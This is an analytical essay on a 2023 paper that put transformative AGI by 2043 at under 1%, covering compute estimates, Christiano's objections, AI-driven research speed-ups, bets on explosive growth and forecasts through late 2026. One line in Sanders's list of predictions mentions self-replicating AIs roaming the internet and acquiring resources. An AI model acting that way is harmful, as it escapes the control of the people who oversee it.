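Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AGI that needs far less computing than a brain, since a call-centre AI, for example, doesn't need a sense of smell. They also allowed for AGI that needs far more, since first versions of a technology are usually inefficient. They gave a 10% chance to each of ten possible computing requirements, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. They combined these with five levels of hardware progress, putting 50% on a tenfold improvement and 40% on a hundredfold one. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16%.

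Nearly 10 of those 16 percentage points come from the lowest level, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less. The paper therefore gives only a 10% chance that AGI could run on Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing, including her safety margin. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called their spread "extremely optimistic" compared with Cotra's view, because it includes AI that needs a thousandth of a brain's computing. But a thousandth of their estimate for the brain is still 10 to 1,000 times Cotra's estimate for the whole brain.

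The total is also sensitive to the exact ceiling. Combinations whose cost rounds to $30 an hour in their grid account for almost another 10 percentage points, so raising the ceiling from $25 to $30 would raise the step's probability from 16% to about 25%.

A commenter who tried the authors' online calculator noticed that the result depended heavily on the figure for the brain. He thought the authors were more confident in that figure than was justified, and guessed that accounting for their own uncertainty about it would double or triple the final probability.

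#### Christiano's objection

Christiano was most sceptical of this part of the paper. He pointed out that AI already did some of the brain's jobs with far less computing than the paper's figure implied. By that figure, copying the human visual system should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI matched people on a range of visual tests. Boston Dynamics' robots, which ran conventional control software, seemed to move better than small animals while using about one FLOP for each synapse in the animal's brain.

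Christiano's sharpest example was self-driving cars. The paper implied less than a 15% chance that by 2043 anyone could match a human brain using 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the equivalent figure for a car is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Christiano thought that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, a hundred times less. He argued that the authors should therefore have been shocked if such cars worked at all, yet they treated the slow progress of self-driving as evidence that AGI was far off.

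Sanders called this an "excellent argument" and admitted that he was resisting it. He said the cars were still much worse than people at handling crowded parking lots, unfamiliar signs or a firefighter waving them past a burning car, and that these abilities might require orders of magnitude more computing. Learning one city's streets is also much narrower than being able to drive anywhere. He then applied the paper's method to driving. If driving takes 1% of a brain, and the estimate is widened by four orders of magnitude each way, the range is 10¹⁴ to 10²³ FLOP/s. The real figure would be at the very bottom of that range, which he found surprising but not shocking.

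That reply defends the method by making it very hard to refute. A range with a billionfold spread will contain almost any result. The only available test result fell at the bottom of the range, and the natural response is to lower the range. Sanders's point about unfamiliar situations is a good reason not to lower it all the way.

Christiano also doubted that the computing needed to simulate a neuron measures the useful work the neuron does. Synapses have many biological functions and constraints, so their chemistry can be complicated even if the computation they perform is simple. Sanders denied that he and Allyn-Feuer thought AGI would need precise simulations, but Christiano couldn't see what else their estimate was based on. Sanders then listed reasons the estimate might be too high, including that the maximum firing rate overstates how much information a neuron carries and that a smaller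 network might have imitated the neuron equally well.

#### How much a lower figure would change

Sanders estimated that reducing the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. At the top of that range, the step's probability rises from 16% to 36% and the overall probability from 0.4% to about 0.9%.

If Cotra was completely right, every level of need in the same grid moves down by a factor of 100,000. Keeping the paper's wide uncertainty, this raises the step's probability to about 66% and the total to 1.6%. Lower needs would also make it easier to produce enough chips and power, but even treating that production as certain raises the total to only about 3.6%. The dispute over the brain could therefore change the paper's answer by a factor of nine and still leave it far below Davidson's.

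### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Sanders told Christiano that the biggest crux between them was probably how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Christiano thought automating research and development would radically shorten the wait for AGI. He reasoned that people need about 20 years of experience to learn to do research, and that AI running at ten times human speed could get the same experience in two. These AI researchers could then work on the robots, chips and algorithms that the other steps require.

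Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that this was possible but unlikely to happen in time, mainly because no earlier technology had taken off in this way. Steam engines made coal cheaper to mine, which made steam engines cheaper to run, yet British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years without a sudden jump. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected early AGI to be expensive and unreliable, and thought companies would take years to learn to use it. They added that a chip factory takes years to build no matter how intelligent the person in charge is.

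The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because Christiano was talking about a technology that does the research itself. With steam engines, people still had to do all the research, so the feedback worked only through lower costs.

Sanders argued more convincingly that AI research isn't short of intelligent people. He said OpenAI had about 400 employees, and that automating half their work would make them as productive as 800 people, which he thought was great but not "path-breaking". Even AI that could do a person's work for the same wage might not change much at first, since AI companies weren't hiring the millions of clever people who already existed. Once labour was cheap, researchers would be waiting for computers to run their experiments.

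Erich Grunewald replied that AI workers would be much more useful than extra people because they could work day and night, share what they learned and copy themselves. He estimated a three- to fourfold gain from round-the-clock work alone. Sanders answered that if AI research is half labour and half capital, with diminishing returns, even a fourfold gain in labour might not matter that much. In the standard economic model with equal shares, output is proportional to the square root of labour times capital, so four times the labour gives only twice the output. This is a reasonable estimate of the first round of the feedback loop, but Davidson models how each round leads to the next, as faster research produces better AI and better AI attracts more investment.

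Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that superhuman AI, or AI cheaper than people, could "wildly accelerate" research, but said that transformative AGI would already have arrived by then. This is a gap in the paper's argument, because by their own definition it might not have. AI that did research brilliantly and cheaply but couldn't clean a hotel room wouldn't meet that definition, yet Christiano expected this kind of AI to make the remaining capabilities arrive sooner.

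Davidson's feedback loop brought the median forward by ten years, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Sanders had guessed a 3% chance of transformative AGI by 2053, so the same shift would have given about 3% for 2043. That probably overstates the effect, since the authors had already allowed for some help from AI. Their estimate for chips includes a small chance that production grows by 85% a year for 15 years.

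### Why Cotra's date came out too late

By early 2026 Cotra's original date looked too late, even though self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. That February, Alexander reviewed her report in Astral Codex Ten to find out what had gone wrong, and concluded that she had been right about most of the hard parts. AI had improved mainly through more computing power, the progress had been steady enough to measure, and she and Davidson had roughly foreseen the growth in spending and the fall in prices.

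Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. John Crox had checked Davidson's model in 2025 against data from the previous five years, and Alexander used Crox's figures. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, they expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, it grew about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

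Cotra had relied mostly on one study, Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers would have no simple test to optimise for. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

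Marius Hobbhahn's contest entry, which used biological anchors to argue for earlier dates, came closer than Cotra's report. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten credits him with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data. Hobbhahn also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander agreed that ranges might have revealed the weak point. As it was, her report gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as forecasters' current median.

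Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a range of nine orders of magnitude for computing needs, but the problem is that it stays fixed over time. They forecast hardware improvement year by year, at about 27% a year on recent trends, but made no such forecast for algorithms, even though they thought success would depend on them. They were at least 99% sure that if human-cost AGI did arrive by 2043, it would be because somebody had found a way to run it on far less computing than a brain uses. Sanders came close to admitting this flaw in 2023, when he told Christiano that they should have modelled the rate of progress because AGI's needs "will decline rapidly over time".

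A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose they were right about the brain, and that in 2023 AGI would have cost 100,000 times too much to run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and hardware improved by 27% a year, costs would fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year and the gap would close by about 2032. But the threefold figure comes from training costs, and running costs may not fall as fast. No one knows, either, whether the algorithms of 2023 could have matched a brain given the same amount of computing.

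Even if the calculation is right, it makes only one of the ten steps close to certain and raises the overall probability to about 2.5%. To reach a much higher estimate, a reader also has to accept Christiano's view that the same progress would make the other steps easier, or that some of them aren't necessary.

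## Use as a sceptical estimate, and events since 2023

Few later works are known to cite the 0.4% estimate. The clearest case of anyone acting on it is a bet Sanders made in 2023 with Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who thought there was a decent chance that AGI would greatly speed up economic growth by 2043.

### The bet with Barnett

The economist Bryan Caplan reproduced the terms of the bet in *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Barnett wins if world output (after inflation) or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 1 January 2043. Because the comparison is with the peak, a recovery from a slump doesn't count. World output normally grows 2–3% a year, so the bet requires growth about ten times as fast.

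If Barnett wins, Sanders pays him what $4,000 invested in July 2023 in VOO, a fund that tracks large American companies, would be worth by then. If neither condition is met, Barnett pays Sanders what $1,000 invested the same way would be worth.

In the passage Caplan quotes, Barnett argues that factories can produce computer hardware much faster than parents can raise children, and that copying software costs almost nothing. The number of AI workers could therefore grow very quickly, and those workers would also invent better AI. He made the broader case in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, where he predicted that automation would probably set off a productivity explosion "later this century", which could be well after 2043.

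The odds are 4 to 1. If p is the chance that Barnett wins, Sanders's expected gain is:

$1,000 × (1 − p) − $4,000 × p = $1,000 − $5,000p

This is zero when p is 20%. Anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth below 20% should want Sanders's side of the bet, including someone who puts it at 15%, nearly 40 times the paper's figure for transformative AGI. So Sanders's acceptance of these odds showed only that he thought the chance was below 20%. To back an estimate of 1%, he would have had to offer $99,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and to back 0.4%, $249,000. Hardly anyone would tie up that much money for twenty years to win $1,000, even if they were sure of their estimate.

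The result won't be strong evidence either, unless Barnett wins. Normal growth until 2043 would favour an estimate of 0.4% over one of 15% by a factor of only about 1.2, because both estimates make that outcome by far the most likely. A win for Barnett would favour the 15% estimate by a factor of nearly 38.

The bet also isn't quite about transformative AGI. Sanders raised this problem himself in a comment on a forecast by Barnett, just before they set up the bet. Barnett had modelled when developers would have enough computing power to train an AGI, and he treated that as the date of explosive economic growth. Sanders asked how likely training an AGI was to cause such growth, and thought Barnett had implicitly put the probability at 100%. He thought early AGI, being expensive and uneven, might need years or decades of improvement before output or energy use rose by 30% in a year.

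This is a good objection to Barnett's forecast, but it also makes the bet a worse test of Sanders's. Transformative AGI could arrive in 2041 and Barnett could still lose because its economic effects came too late. He could also win if AI did all the world's office work but no physical work, which would fall short of the paper's definition.

### Caplan's copy, and a larger bet in 2026

Caplan made a similar bet with Barnett for half the money, $2,000 against $500, also invested in an index of large American companies. He left out the energy condition, so Barnett has only one way to win, and they agreed to cancel the bet if either dies before it is settled. Caplan said they used the index because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. He also admitted that Barnett would probably beat him in an earlier bet on AI.

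His case against explosive growth is mostly about politics. He thought Barnett had fallen for the illusion that whatever you are thinking about is more important than it really is. He expected even very good technology to meet hundreds of bottlenecks, and regulators to slow it down as they had slowed nuclear power. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to get building permits, but the bet only requires output to rise by 30%. One of his readers pointed out that countries that held out against AI might be outcompeted by the others, which is a decent answer to an argument about national regulators.

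On the prediction website Metaculus, 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning (*Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 2024). At that probability, his side of the bet is worth about $125 to him, before any growth in the index. The forecasters still gave explosive growth a 15% chance, which is far above 0.4%.

In August 2026 a new group bet on explosive growth at the same odds, for much more money. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the optimists win if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine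 and important.

The growth threshold is half as high as in Barnett's bets, but the deadline is nine years earlier. The bet is good evidence that serious scepticism about AI and growth survived into 2026. As with Sanders, though, Moll and Ho revealed only that they put the chance below 20%.

### What Sanders said would change his mind

Sanders also gave his critics some outcomes to check before 2043. On the forum LessWrong, he and a critic agreed that they differed over how close GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, was to automating remote work. Sanders thought it was far from doing so. He would give the critic a point if GPT-5 or GPT-6 automated most remote work, and himself a point if that took until GPT-8 or later. If the models transformed jobs gradually and GPT-7 finally automated them, they could call it a tie.

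No model had automated most remote work by October 2026. That month, Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. The point is still undecided, and the test has an obvious weakness because OpenAI decides what to call its models. GPT-8 could arrive in 2027 or 2035, and those dates would have very different implications for a forecast about 2043.

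Sanders also listed things that he predicted would not exist by 2030. Several need a body or a vehicle:

- AI drivers that can cope with the roads of every country
- robots that can climb into an ordinary car, such as a 2017 Prius, and drive away
- AI that does his housework
- AI swimming instructors
- AI shop workers

The others were AI managers, AI chief executives running their own companies, AI that could do all of his 2023 job at OpenAI, and self-replicating AIs roaming the internet and acquiring resources.

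The list is more useful than the bet because it will be settled much sooner, but it needs clearer rules. Sanders didn't say whether one robot cleaning one home in a demonstration would count, or how many decisions a human could make for an AI chief executive before it no longer counted as one. The prediction about his own job looks the most likely to be wrong, because he was a research engineer and several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research next.

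He was more precise about self-driving cars. Christiano had pressed him, arguing that if full self-driving was likely within ten years, its slow progress was poor evidence that AGI was more than twenty years away. Christiano put the chance of human-level self-driving within ten years at perhaps 80%. He admitted he had already lost one bet on the subject. In 2017 he had expected the public to be able to hail driverless taxis in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023, but the real number was one at most.

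Sanders gave a 75% chance that in 2030 a tourist would still drive better than an AI in an unfamiliar city. He then said how different results in 2030 would affect his view of AGI:

| Self-driving by 2030 | Effect on Sanders's estimate |
|---|---|
| Taxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Lower |
| Taxis are common across the US but rare elsewhere, and few people own a self-driving car | None |
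| Cars are better than people on a wide range of measures, not only crashes | Higher |
| Cars quickly learn new places, signs and rules, and spread to every country | Much higher |

These are sensible tests because they require the ability to cope with somewhere new, which he thought AI lacked. They also mean that a big commercial success in American cities would not change his forecast. He had predicted a slow, city-by-city rollout starting in the US as early as 2018, so he could fairly say he wasn't making excuses after the fact.

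### Fast progress, little economic effect

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters underestimated AI. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he hadn't expected for more than three years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

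The forecasters with the best records on world events did worst, along with the general public. This matters because "Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely" cites its authors' forecasting records as a reason to take a surprising number seriously. Todd found that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

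Sanders had already answered this kind of evidence. He said that GPT-4 passing the bar exam while still failing at basic reasoning should lead people to conclude both that AGI was closer than they had thought and that passing exams was further from AGI than they had thought. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well, since AI has solved hundreds of open mathematics problems and most people still have their jobs. At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks. But the same reply could be given to any test score, however high, so only effects on actual work can settle the question.

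The progress does count against Sanders on one point. In the forum debate, a reader gave an 80% chance that the algorithms of 2023 would produce AGI if a model were trained with 10⁵⁰ FLOP, an impossibly large amount of computation, on every computer file and every winnable computer game. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. He thought that AI would need new algorithms and a lot of real-world experience. Nobody can run that experiment, but Todd attributes the progress since then to four familiar methods, including more training and more computing time for each answer, and all four have kept working. Scaling up existing methods has gone much further than one would have expected from Sanders's answer, at least for work done on a computer.

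AI companies' revenue has also exceeded expectations. Forecasters with strong records expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. By September, Anthropic's revenue alone was about $65 billion a year. That is 16 times the company's 2023 valuation, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had read as a sign of investors' doubts, so the valuation was a poor guide to the next three years. But in the paper's example, a company that captured a tenth of the value of transformative AGI would earn $10 trillion a year, and Anthropic's revenue is less than 1% of that.

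### Among the forecasts of late 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

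| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all work at human cost or less by 2043 | 0.4% |
| Metaculus | World output up 30% in one year by 2043 | 15% |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026 | US output per person up 15% in one year by the end of 2033 | 20% (break-even) |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |

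Their main evidence came from METR, a group that measures AI systems' abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If labour and capital matter equally in AI research, as Sanders assumed in 2023, nearly tripling the research staff would produce the same speed-up. If METR is right, the feedback he expected to be weak is already substantial.

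METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would not surprise it. The update also surprised the people who made it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. They called their attempt to explain the miss highly preliminary, and since one report moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back.

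Lifland and colleagues also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down much, though they urged the industry to do so. The paper gives a 37% chance that regulation or a delay caused by AI would push transformative AGI past 2043, so part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from which delays they include.

If AI that can do all white-collar work arrives by 2028, the paper's step for algorithms becomes close to certain, and arguably so do its steps for fast learning and running costs. Setting those three to 100% and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the paper's estimate from 0.4% to about 10%, the bottom of the contest judges' range. Even 10% is probably too low, because the AI would then have 15 years to help design robots and build chip factories. Anyone who finds the November forecast believable therefore has to reject the 0.4% estimate, even if they accept all the paper's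 claims about robots, chips and war.

Some sceptics' estimates remain well below the judges' range. In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000, and thought it less likely than being struck by lightning over the same period. However, the chance of a lightning strike can be estimated from past strikes, and AGI has no comparable record. In 2022 forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that recruits people with strong forecasting records, gave a more moderate estimate of a 12% chance of AGI by 2043. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and forecasters like them have since been among the slowest to see how fast AI was improving.

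Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders is known to have published a new estimate. During the 2023 debate Sanders conceded that GPT's success should make people expect AGI sooner and with less computing power, and that a framework based on the brain couldn't easily take this into account. "Perhaps we oversimplified here," he wrote, though he thought their error bars were so wide that only a large change would make much difference. Later in the debate he apologised for seeming disingenuous and said he would probably stop posting on the forum for a while.
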